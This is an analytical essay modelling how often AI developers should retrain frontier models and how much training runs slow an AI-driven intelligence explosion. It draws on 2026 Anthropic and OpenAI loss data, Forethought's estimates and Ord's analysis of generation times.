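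The square root also makes the best interval less sensitive to errors in $g$. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If software efficiency used to triple every year, doubling the speed makes it grow ninefold a year, close to the tenfold example. The best interval is 2 months at the low end of METR's range and 1.3 months at the high end.

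A week is short for a frontier run, but it may be realistic for a company that could use all its chips at once. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic published in December, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. A million H100s running at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed would do $10^{26}$ operations in three to eight days. Generating synthetic data for the run would add to that.

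ε is probably below 1 today, because humans still do part of the research. The benchmark and productivity estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply an ε of a little over 0.5, which is probably too high because they rest on self-reported gains. At ε = 0.5, a week-long run should come every 2.2 months with tenfold yearly gains, and training takes 11 percent of chip-time.

### Where the approximation fails

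The rule works only when both losses are small. It treats the model as falling behind throughout the interval, but methods stop improving while every chip is training. An outdated model also improves the methods more slowly, so it falls behind at a decreasing rate.

A fuller calculation includes both effects. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the gain in efficiency since the last run began. During the research period, which lasts $P-c$, it grows as

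$$\frac{dx}{dt}=g\,e^{-\varepsilon x},$$

where $g$ is now the growth rate with an up-to-date model and every chip in research. This assumes that progress would be steady if the model were always up to date, which corresponds to returns to research effort of $r = 1$. Solving for $x$ and dividing by the length of the round gives average growth of

$$\frac{\ln\left(1+\varepsilon g(P-c)\right)}{\varepsilon P}.$$

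The best interval is the $P$ that makes this largest. At ε = 1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Efficiency growth | Whole-cluster run | Simple rule: interval and training share | Fuller calculation: interval and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1 week | 1.6 months, 15% | 1.9 months, 13% |
| Doubling every month | 1 week | 25 days, 29% | 35 days, 21% |
| Tenfold a year | 3 months | 5.6 months, 54% | 9.5 months, 32% |
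| Doubling every month | 3 months | 2.9 months, over 100% | 6.8 months, 44% |

For week-long runs, the simple rule is good enough. Even with monthly doubling, following it instead of the fuller calculation lowers the growth rate by only about 3 percent. For the three-month run with monthly doubling, the rule gives an interval shorter than the run, which is impossible. Under both the rule and the fuller calculation, faster progress shortens the interval less than proportionally and raises the training share.

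Real runs don't take the whole cluster, so $c$ should be the research that one run displaces. A three-month run on 40 percent of the chips, with a parallel-research exponent of 0.5, displaces as much research as stopping all research for about three weeks. With ε = 0.5 and tenfold yearly gains, the rule gives an interval of just under four months. The new model's recipe is also three months old when the run ends, but that delay is the same however often the developer retrains, so to a first approximation it doesn't affect the best interval.

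The constant ε is harder to defend. If a slightly better model can suddenly take over a whole type of research task, the developer should time its training runs around that jump, which a smooth formula can't predict. The rule also leaves out the safety testing and staff time that every new model needs, both of which are reasons to retrain less often.

### Stronger models or cheaper runs

So far each run has used the same amount of chip-time, so every efficiency gain has gone into a stronger model. Forethought's report on retraining describes how a developer can instead use a doubling in training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and in half the time if the work can be divided efficiently among the chips.

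The less compute a training run needs, the more often it makes sense to retrain. Halving $c$ shortens the best interval by 29 percent. In the tenfold example with ε = 1, halving $c$ would cut the interval from 48 days to 34, training's share of chip-time from 15 percent to 11, and the total loss in the simple rule from 30 percent to 21.

Every model in the sequence is now weaker, with half the effective compute it could have had, so at ε = 1 it does research half as fast. Halving research speed to recover nine percentage points of lost research is not worthwhile.

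How long the run should be can be worked out in the same illustrative way. Assume that twice the training compute is worth as much to research as methods twice as efficient. For a given interval $P$, the gain per round then depends on run length only through

$$c^{\varepsilon}(P-c),$$

which is largest when

$$\frac{c}{P}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Training should take half the chip-time at ε = 1, a third at ε = 0.5 and 9 percent at ε = 0.1. These shares don't depend on how fast efficiency grows, so a developer that can choose both run length and retraining interval responds to faster progress by shortening both in proportion. At ε = 0.5, if efficiency goes from growing tenfold a year to doubling every month, the best interval becomes 2.4 times shorter. It would become at most 1.9 times shorter if run length were fixed.

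This calculation is too favourable to long runs. Developers usually use some of the extra training compute to make the model bigger, and a bigger model needs more chips for each copy, so the same chips run fewer AI researchers. Better methods don't have that drawback. The ε for run length should therefore be lower than the ε for methods, and the best training share should be lower than this calculation suggests.

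Anthropic's figures also suggest that training runs need fairly little compute. The Chinese report draws on data that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need a great deal of it. A developer with a million H100s that did one such run every five months would use only 2 to 5 percent of its chip-time on it, far less than a third. Either longer runs add much less to research than better methods do, or most of the training compute goes into the data and reinforcement learning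 around the run.

### Intervals between models in 2026

Developers introduce new model names more often than they pretrain new models. Kaplan's data help to show which models had new pretraining. They give pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with the same loss may share a pretrained base, though equal losses don't prove it. An article in 机器之心 gives these losses for Anthropic's 2026 models. It dates Fable 5.2 to September in one place, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

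| Month | Released model | Loss | Unreleased internal model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 0.250 | |
| June | Fable 5 | 0.250 | |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 0.225 |

The four gaps between these releases, from April to November, averaged about seven and a half weeks. That is close to the 1.6 months in the first example, but some of the releases were probably updates. Fable 5 has the same loss as Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1's loss is only 0.002 lower, yet it scored 4.7 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so most of its improvement probably came after pretraining. Earlier models showed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had practically identical losses, while their scores rose by about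 ten points.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have clearly lower losses, which also differ from each other, so they are probably separate pretrained models. But Anthropic post-trained them in the same batch, so they belong to one generation. On this reading, a new generation arrived with Opus 5.5, about five months after Mythos Preview. In March 2025, Forethought gave the usual gap as one to two years.

A five-month interval would be best for the run on 40 percent of the chips if ε were a little under 0.3. That value is plausible while humans still direct much of the research. The interval isn't a measurement of ε, though, because Anthropic also considers customers and competition when timing its models.

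The internal models matter more for the feedback loop because a company can use them for research before the public sees them. Their losses fell twice in three months, and Kaplan confirms that the lowest loss belongs to the strongest model Anthropic now uses internally. If each drop came from a new pretraining run, Anthropic was retraining about every six weeks. But the models could also be successive versions from one long run, or models of different sizes, and the losses alone aren't enough to tell which.

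OpenAI's data show a similar acceleration but no clear schedule. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, about one every four months. Several were not new bases in any useful sense. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, and o3's was barely lower. Since February 2026, loss on OpenAI's own code has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster than before. An unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap equal to a little over two months of progress at that rate.

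That sevenfold figure shouldn't go into the rule as $g$. METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the same fall in loss doesn't always produce the same gain in research ability.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic lengthened its retraining interval by moving its next pretraining run from November to January. Explaining the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the leading American companies are. However, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, with research and development continuing in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

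The interval rule shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the developer was already retraining at the best interval, and its chips do research until the postponed run begins. Delaying the run by a time $D$, then returning to the usual interval, costs research worth

$$\frac{\varepsilon gD^2}{2}.$$

The first day of delay loses almost no research, because near the best interval the benefit of retraining less often nearly cancels the harm from using an older model. The loss then grows with the square of the delay. With tenfold yearly gains, a six-week delay loses 2.8 days of research at ε = 0.5 and 5.6 days at ε = 1. With monthly doubling, the losses are 10 and 20 days. The match with the AI Futures Project's estimate is partly luck, since the inputs are rough, but one should expect a loss of days instead of weeks if research carries on.

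How the freed chips are used matters much more. If the postponed run would have used 40 percent of the developer's chips, and those chips were used for something other than capabilities research during the six weeks, the developer would lose another nine and a half days at a parallel-research exponent of 0.5. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes deliberately moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

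The AI Futures Project's model may also understate the importance of a new training run. In its 2025 version, software gains took effect without retraining, so almost any delay in training would seem to do little harm. Gould and Bostock used the later version to simulate waiting periods, so it can at least represent research by older models.

The postponed run will start with better methods, and probably with more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months. If the company starts its research a year late, it can reproduce the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. At the same growth rate, a run that needed 40 percent of the chips in November would need 34 percent six weeks later. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a related reason not to delay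 training as a safety measure, which is that unused algorithmic improvements accumulate during the delay, so the next model makes a larger jump.

Another objection is that Anthropic might not have trained much sooner anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining its next models and been about to move the compute to post-training as part of a normal cycle. The strong internal model from November, disclosed four days after that comment, is consistent with this. But Amodei describes a run originally planned for November, and another commenter replied that such a public claim, if false, would risk being exposed by a whistleblower.

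### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic will also keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. In the interval rule, a wait of length $w$ makes the model doing the research older by $w$ at every moment, which adds a loss of $\varepsilon gw$. That term doesn't depend on $P$, so a wait shorter than the interval slows research without changing how often the developer should retrain. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and tenfold yearly gains, a 14-day wait slows research by about 4 percent, equivalent to losing 16 days of research a year.

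A short wait for every model can therefore slow progress more than one long delay. Lifland makes the same comparison and expects a 14-day wait for each model throughout the takeoff to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry, Lifland expects delays of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days wholly inadequate and supposes there may be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

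Lifland's figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could benefit from retraining in steps too small to count. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until the rule applies.

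## How much retraining slows the feedback loop

The interval rule assumed that software efficiency grows at a steady rate. In a software intelligence explosion, that rate keeps rising, so a training run of fixed length spans more and more progress. Tom Davidson's March 2025 note for Forethought estimates how much retraining delays the explosion. The estimate is about 20 percent from a theoretical argument but about threefold from a spreadsheet model. Forethought labels the note as rough and has limited confidence in its methods.

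### One extra doubling

Forethought measures acceleration by the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. Call this number $N$. Forethought's best guess is about 5 once AI does all the research, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. In the growth law,

$$N=\frac{1}{\lambda-\beta}=\frac{r}{\lambda(r-1)},$$

so with no parallel penalty ($\lambda=1$), $N=5$ corresponds to returns to research effort of $r=1.25$.

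That count leaves out training. To include it, Forethought treats AI development as two steps in series, improving the software and then retraining the model. The cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the time needed to improve the software. The developer then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time. The pace therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of every five. Each software doubling takes 89 percent as long as the one before it instead of 87 percent, and the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

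In this argument, retraining always adds exactly one to the number of software doublings needed before the pace of progress doubles, so it can slow an acceleration but never stop it. The slowdown is proportionally largest for the most explosive forecasts. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining raises that to two, but at $N=10$ the increase is only 10 percent. In online comments, Davidson has suggested medians of about 1.2 for $r$ and 0.4 for $\lambda$. Davidson did not combine them, but together they give $N=15$, a very gradual acceleration that retraining would slow by only 7 percent.

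The sixth doubling helps only if training can be split efficiently across the chips. If the training run can't be shortened from 3 months, halving a 12-month software step cuts the full cycle from 15 months to 9, making it two-thirds faster rather than twice as fast.

Developers also have to want shorter runs. Suppose the software step takes 12 months, the run takes three and $N=5$. Spending one software doubling on a better model speeds up the software step by 15 percent, which saves 1.6 months. Spending it on a shorter run saves 1.5 months, so the developer has no strong preference. If the software step takes only two months, a shorter run still saves 1.5 months, but a better model saves only about eight days. A company that releases a new generation every five months, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2026, therefore has much more reason to shorten its runs than a company that takes a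 year or more between models.

### The spreadsheet model

The spreadsheet starts on the day a developer finishes training an AGI, after a run that used $10^{29}$ operations over 100 days. Half of the chips from that run then do research, and the other half continue training the model. If all of them did research, cumulative research effort would double in about 30 days, so with half of them it takes about 60. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute spent on training.

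Forethought compares this with a version in which every better algorithm immediately makes the researchers more productive. That version fits improvements such as better prompting, better tool use and cheaper inference. The table gives Forethought's results and the value of $r$ that each $N$ implies at $\lambda=1$.

| | $N=4.3$ | $N=3$ | $N=2$ | $N=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied $r$ | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
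| Initial software doubling time, in months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Length of explosion without retraining, in months | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Length with retraining, first run 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Slowdown | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Length with retraining, first run 30 days | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |
| Slowdown | 2 | 2 | not given | 2.5 |

In the equations, the explosion ends when capability becomes infinite, though Forethought expects real progress to reach some other limit first. It concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have already become much shorter or gains that need no retraining turn out to be large.

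The note doesn't print the model's equations, but its description is detailed enough to reconstruct them. Let $Q$ be cumulative research and $F$ the total effective compute in the model's training, with both equal to 1 at the start, and measure time in days. Then

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\frac{F}{60},\qquad \frac{dF}{dt}=\frac{A}{200},\qquad A=Q^{r}.$$

The 200 is the number of days half the chips would need to repeat the original run. At $r=1.5$, these equations give $F$ values of 1.6 on day 60, 2.6 on day 100 and 13 on day 200. Forethought's table of effective training compute has 1.6, 2.5 and 13, so the reconstruction is probably close to the real spreadsheet.

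The text around that table in Forethought's note conflicts with it, describing the rise as more than threefold by day 100 and 100-fold by day 200. The table is almost certainly right, since the reconstructed model doesn't reach 100-fold until about day 285. In the results for 30-day runs, a heading defines $N$ as the number of software doublings per doubling of research, which is $r$, but the results make sense only if $N$ keeps its earlier meaning.

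The two starting speeds are compatible because 60 days is the time for cumulative research to double and 35 days is the time for software to double. At $r=1.5$, software doubles when cumulative research has risen by 59 percent, which takes 59 percent of 60 days, or about 35 days.

Retraining slows the explosion mainly by delaying its start. By day 60 the developer's algorithms are three or four times as efficient as at the start, but its researchers are only 1.6 times as productive, because two months of training on half the chips adds little to a model already trained for 100 days on all of them. Without the wait for retraining, the researchers would be eight times as productive by then. Their productivity would double in 25 days instead of 80, and rise 100-fold in 94 days instead of 285. The slowdown is therefore about threefold at these milestones too, not only at the point where the equations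 reach infinity.

### Lost chips and outdated researchers

Training has two effects on research that Forethought doesn't separate: research has fewer chips, and the AI researchers lag behind the newest methods. The separation here is an inference from Forethought's published numbers.

As in the earlier derivation with a constant training share, losing research chips only lowers the constant multiplier in the growth law. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the law for fully automated research in the same form, with research compute raised to the power $\lambda$. Halving the research chips therefore divides the pace by $2^{\lambda}$ at every level of software, so the explosion takes $2^{\lambda}$ times as long. It takes twice as long at $\lambda=1$ but only 1.3 times as long at Davidson's 0.4, which Davidson admits has little evidence behind it. Chan and colleagues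 average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and get 1.40, which would make it 2.6 times as long. A value above 1 means that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, which seems unlikely for a workforce of millions.

Forethought describes the version without retraining as using all the chips for research and the version with retraining as using half. If so, at $\lambda=1$ halving the research chips accounts for a factor of 2 in the 3.2-fold slowdown, and the lag accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. But Forethought also says that it used the same parameters in both spreadsheets, and that software would initially double in 35 days in both if the workforce stayed fixed. This conflicts with its description of the chip split, because twice as many research chips would cut the 35 days to about 18.

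Judging by the reported durations, both spreadsheets seem to start at the slower, half-chip pace. Without retraining, the reconstructed equations reach infinity after $60/(r-1)$ days if research begins at that pace, and in half that time if it begins at the full pace. At $r=1.5$, that is four months from the half-chip pace or two from the full pace, and Forethought reports five. For the four columns of the table, the half-chip start gives 6.6, 4, 2.7 and 1 months, fairly close to the reported 8, 5, 3 and 1.3. The equations with retraining give 24, 15, 9 and 4 months, compared with the reported 27, 16, 10 and 4.6. The reported figures are all somewhat longer, as expected from a spreadsheet that advances several days per step.

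The threefold slowdown therefore probably comes entirely from training lag, and the chips diverted to training cause a further slowdown. In the reconstruction, a developer that could put every chip into research and never had to train would finish in two months, compared with 15 for the developer that trains, so the two effects together make the explosion between seven and eight times as long at $\lambda=1$.

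The threefold figure is still the better correction for most takeoff forecasts, because a starting speed based on past progress already reflects the lost chips. Only a forecaster who calculates research speed from the developer's whole stock of chips needs to correct for both.

Despite the lag, the developer in the reconstruction wouldn't gain by moving more chips into training, because half is already close to the best share. At 40 percent the explosion takes the same 15 months, and at 20 percent it takes 17. This agrees with the previous section's formula for run length, which put half the chip-time into training when doubling effective compute makes a model twice as good at research. Forethought makes the same assumption here. If extra training helps less than that, the best share is smaller and the lag slows the explosion more, because the developer has a less effective way to reduce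 it.

### Run length and the pace of research

Forethought attributes the gap between its two estimates to their different starting points. The theoretical argument assumes that developers gradually shorten training runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short when the explosion begins. The spreadsheet starts with software doubling about every month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025, while a training run still takes 100 days. The spreadsheet therefore fits a sudden, unexpected automation of AI research better than a gradual one. Shortening the first run to 30 days cuts the slowdown from threefold to twofold, which supports this explanation.

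A separate model makes it possible to check this. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay $\tau$ (tau) between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting improvement in research. Burtsev then follows what happens to a small extra gain. If the gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, AI progress amplifies itself. In the notation used here, with AI doing all the research, the extra gain grows at a rate $m$ that satisfies

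$$m+g\beta=g\lambda e^{-m\tau},$$

where $g$ is the current growth rate of software efficiency. The rate $m$ is positive whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, whatever the delay. This is the familiar threshold of $r=1$, so Burtsev's model supports Forethought's claim that retraining doesn't decide whether progress accelerates.

The delay does slow the gain's growth. Burtsev doesn't calculate the slowdown for training runs, but we can use the equation to illustrate it. The last column shows how many times longer a small gain takes to grow by a given factor with the delay than without it, at $\lambda=1$ and $r=1.5$.

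| Software doubles every | Delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3 months | 1.2 |
| 4.5 months | 3 months | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2.9 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.6 |

The same equation therefore gives a slowdown of about 20 percent at the pace of early 2025 and about threefold at the spreadsheet's pace. The match at 20 percent is partly a coincidence, since Forethought's figure depends on $N$ and this one hardly changes if $r$ is 1.25 instead. But the equation shows that the slowdown depends mainly on the ratio of a run's length to the time software takes to double. In Forethought's theoretical argument, runs shorten in step with faster research, so that ratio never rises. In the spreadsheet it does rise, because research becomes ten times faster while runs stay the same length.

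The second row of the table assumes that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues adopt for recent progress. At that pace, a three-month delay already slows the feedback loop more than it did in early 2025. Burtsev also shows that speeding up research can't fully make up for a fixed delay, because $m$ stays below $\ln(r)/\tau$ however fast research becomes. With $r=1.5$ and a three-month delay, a small gain would take at least five months to double.

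AI has been taking over research gradually, as the theoretical argument assumes. Anthropic's measure of the R&D work that AI completes rose quickly in 2026, but not all at once. It is less clear that training runs have been getting shorter. For run length, Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by Emberson and Edelman, *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, whose title implies that runs were still lengthening then. But the compute figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that a run of about a week may already be possible.

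A week-long run would change the spreadsheet's result a great deal. If the AGI in the reconstruction had taken 10 days to train instead of 100, the explosion would last a little over five months with retraining and four without, a slowdown of about a third. Shorter waits account for only part of that improvement. Because the original run is so short, the developer also soon uses several times as much physical compute on continued training as it did on the original model. The 10-day case leaves out the time needed for making synthetic data, long reinforcement learning and safety tests, any of which could take longer than pretraining.

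### Starting each model from scratch

The note's title refers to retraining models from scratch, but its spreadsheet doesn't model this. It adds new training to the old at whatever efficiency the developer has reached that day, so one operation on day 60 counts for three or four operations from the original training. That is reasonable for a new data recipe or a better reinforcement-learning method, but not for a new architecture, which usually can't use the old model's weights. The developer then has to reteach the new model everything the old one learned before gaining anything.

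Forethought mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil made a version of the model in which each system must be trained from scratch, but gives no results from it. A separate rough calculation with the same starting values estimates how much this could delay the first successor. Suppose the developer wants a model with twice the effective training compute of its AGI. If it can move all its chips at once, the fastest plan is to use them all for research for 45 days and then for training for 50. The new model is ready on day 96. In Forethought's continuous version, the model's effective compute doubles by about day 80, so training from scratch delays the successor by only about 16 days.

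Retraining slows the loop much more if the developer keeps half its chips in research during the run. The best plan then is to start training on day 69 and finish on day 136. In return, the developer has two more months of research to use in the model after that, whereas the developer that stopped all research has none. These figures cover one successor, so they don't show how long a whole intelligence explosion would take. They suggest that the continuous version is a tolerable approximation if a developer can concentrate its chips on training, and too optimistic if it can't.

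If continued training can add most of the gains to the existing model, a developer may also be able to save the remaining improvements until they justify training from scratch. Erdil's version would then be too pessimistic for most rounds, and Forethought's would be too optimistic for the few in which the architecture changes.

### Evidence on long training runs

None of these estimates comes from observing a developer whose research was accelerating. In a September 2026 review of the evidence on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold it back: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and time-intensive processes. They write that they "lack direct evidence" on how much of a bottleneck time-intensive processes would be. The most important of these processes appears to be training runs, which can take three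 months or more.

Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways to avoid long training runs. Developers can repeatedly improve the same model after pretraining, or they can make training more efficient, so that a system needs less of it to reach a given level of capability. They consider it unclear how far either approach can go. Forethought's sixth doubling uses the second approach.

Their own illustration of an explosion leaves out training delays. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they calculate that fully automated research would become ten times faster within about 17 months. In that calculation each software doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, which makes $N$ about 2.6. If retraining raises $N$ to 3.6, as Forethought's theoretical argument implies, the same tenfold increase takes about 23 months. The 23-month figure is also illustrative, and it keeps the assumption that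 training runs get shorter as research speeds up. If runs stayed at three months, the estimate would be too short, because by the end a single run would span more than six software doublings at the new pace.

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues argue that software feedback loops are fast because developers can put improved AI systems back into research "almost immediately", whereas new hardware takes years. But an improvement that requires training can't be used until the training is finished, and that wait accounts for nearly all of the lag in Forethought's spreadsheet.

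Better models don't automatically remove the wait for retraining. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation needn't make the next one quicker, and that the growing resources needed to check new systems could also limit progress. In Forethought's theoretical argument, runs get shorter only because the developer gives up one doubling of capability in every six. A company in a close race might prefer the stronger model, especially if customers and investors judge it by its best system. Its runs would then be longer than the argument assumes, and its slowdown would be closer to the one in the spreadsheet.

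Companies could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing their methods. Chan and colleagues propose reporting that includes how much training runs and experiments hold back progress. Burtsev lists the length of the development cycle as one of the quantities outsiders could use to tell self-amplifying progress from progress that is merely fast. The useful dates for each model are when the developer fixed the training recipe, when the run ended and when the model began doing research. With those dates and a measure of software progress, an outsider could express the delay as a number of software doublings and see whether that number was growing.

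## Whether the rounds can keep getting shorter

Forethought's lower estimate, in which retraining lengthens an explosion by about 20 percent, assumes that training runs get shorter as research gets faster. Ord asks how short the runs can get, and shows that this limit constrains how explosive the growth can be.

In takeoff models written as continuous equations, such as the growth law, improvement compounds at every instant. If the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. But improvements that need retraining arrive in rounds, which Ord compares to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. With 30 metres between them, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to describe well, whereas a round of AI development can last months.

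### Generation time and doubling time

Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If round $n$ takes time $G_n$ and raises capability from $A_{n-1}$ to $A_n$, then

$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{G_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}.$$

Two hypothetical developers could have the same doubling times, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, but different round lengths. The first takes three months over every round, and its rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The second doubles capability in every round, and its rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. After six months, the first developer has finished two rounds and is eight times as capable as at the start. The second would have finished infinitely many rounds, because its round lengths add up to six months.

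Doubling times therefore can't show whether growth is heading for a singularity, and neither can rising growth rates. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every future date. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

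### When growth reaches infinity

Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Capability grows without bound in finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} G_n<\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(A_n-A_{n-1})=\infty.$$

The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date, and the gains must add up to an infinite total, so that capability grows without limit.

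With a fixed round length, the first condition fails. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite however fast the gains grow. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never go below some minimum. The condition can also fail when rounds shrink towards zero, if they shrink too slowly. For example, if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time still grows without limit as rounds are added.

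The requirement on the gains is much weaker. It is enough for each round to add the same amount, as long as the rounds shorten quickly. A singularity therefore depends mostly on shortening the rounds.

In the continuous growth law, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord argues that when improvement comes in rounds, the default becomes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

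Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result without separate rounds. They keep the growth law but make the AI workforce depend on the software that existed a fixed time $\tau$ earlier, to represent the time taken by training and deployment. During any period of length $\tau$, the workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so it can't grow without bound within the period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore removes the singularity.

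Growth is still extremely fast with a delay of length $\tau$, because the logarithm of software efficiency eventually grows by a factor of $r$ in every period of that length. With the estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged ($r=1.386$) and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after one doubling and a trillionfold gain after two. In the same equation without a delay, software efficiency reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The logarithm's growth rate with the delay, $\ln(r)/\tau$, equals the upper limit in Burtsev's model.

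The proof covers only models in which all feedback is subject to the delay, so it does not cover gains that reach the AI researchers immediately, without a training run.

### How the chip split limits run length

Ord doesn't discuss how a developer divides its chips, but the following short step, which is this text's own, connects the two subjects. Let $C_n$ be the physical compute of the $n$th training run in chip-days, $H$ the developer's stock of chips, and $\phi_n$ the fraction of the stock that works on the run. The run then takes

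$$\frac{C_n}{\phi_n H}\ \text{days}.$$

With $H$ fixed, a run gets shorter only if it needs less compute or takes a larger share of the chips. The developer in the earlier example, with a million chips, uses 400,000 of them for about 90 days, or about 36 million chip-days. Moving every chip to the run would shorten it to about 36 days but would stop all other work. Runs could then get shorter only by needing less compute.

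Generation times can therefore approach zero only if the compute in each run does too, while the resulting models keep improving. Developers can use efficiency gains to reduce the compute in each run, but in Forethought's argument only one software doubling in six is used this way. At that rate, a 100-day run would still take about 10 days after a millionfold gain in efficiency.

Suppose instead that runs halve in length every time, taking 100 days, 50, 25 and so on, and that everything else in the round is instantaneous. All the runs together take

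$$100+50+25+\dots=200\ \text{days}.$$

If the first training run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, the tenth run lasts under five hours and the twentieth about 16 seconds. Infinitely many runs would finish before day 200, and if each new model is better than the last, that means infinitely many improvements by then. But on a constant share of the chips, each run has half the compute of the one before, so software efficiency has to double every round just to keep the models equally good. For effective compute to double each round, software efficiency has to quadruple.

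Suppose no run can take less than seven days. The first four runs take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, and every later run takes a week. Day 200 falls during the sixth run, and the rounds go on indefinitely. If each round multiplies capability by a constant, growth becomes exponential and the singularity disappears.

That exponential can be very steep. If each round doubles capability, a year of weekly rounds multiplies it by $2^{52}$, or more than four quadrillion. If runs could keep halving, capability would grow without limit as day 200 approached, passing both a thousandfold and a millionfold gain just before then. With the floor, the developer reaches a thousandfold gain after about 230 days, only a month later, and a millionfold gain after about 300 days.

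Once training runs reach their minimum length, efficiency gains no longer shorten the round, but they can free chips for research. Suppose the minimum is a week and a run needs seven million chip-days, so it occupies all one million of the developer's chips for that week. If a better method halves the compute needed, the next run still takes a week but leaves half the chips free for AI researchers and experiments. The developer could instead use all the chips to train a stronger model in the same week.

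### Why a floor is likely

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but the improvements probably run out soon if the underlying model never changes. Feedback loops that improve more of the system take longer, from months for better pretraining to decades for a new method of making chips. Automation might shorten each of these a great deal, but Ord expects each to have steps that need some minimum time.

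In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) attributes such minimum times to steps in training runs and experiments that have to happen one after another. For instance, a training run of 300,000 weight updates, at two seconds each, would last about a week no matter how many chips it used.

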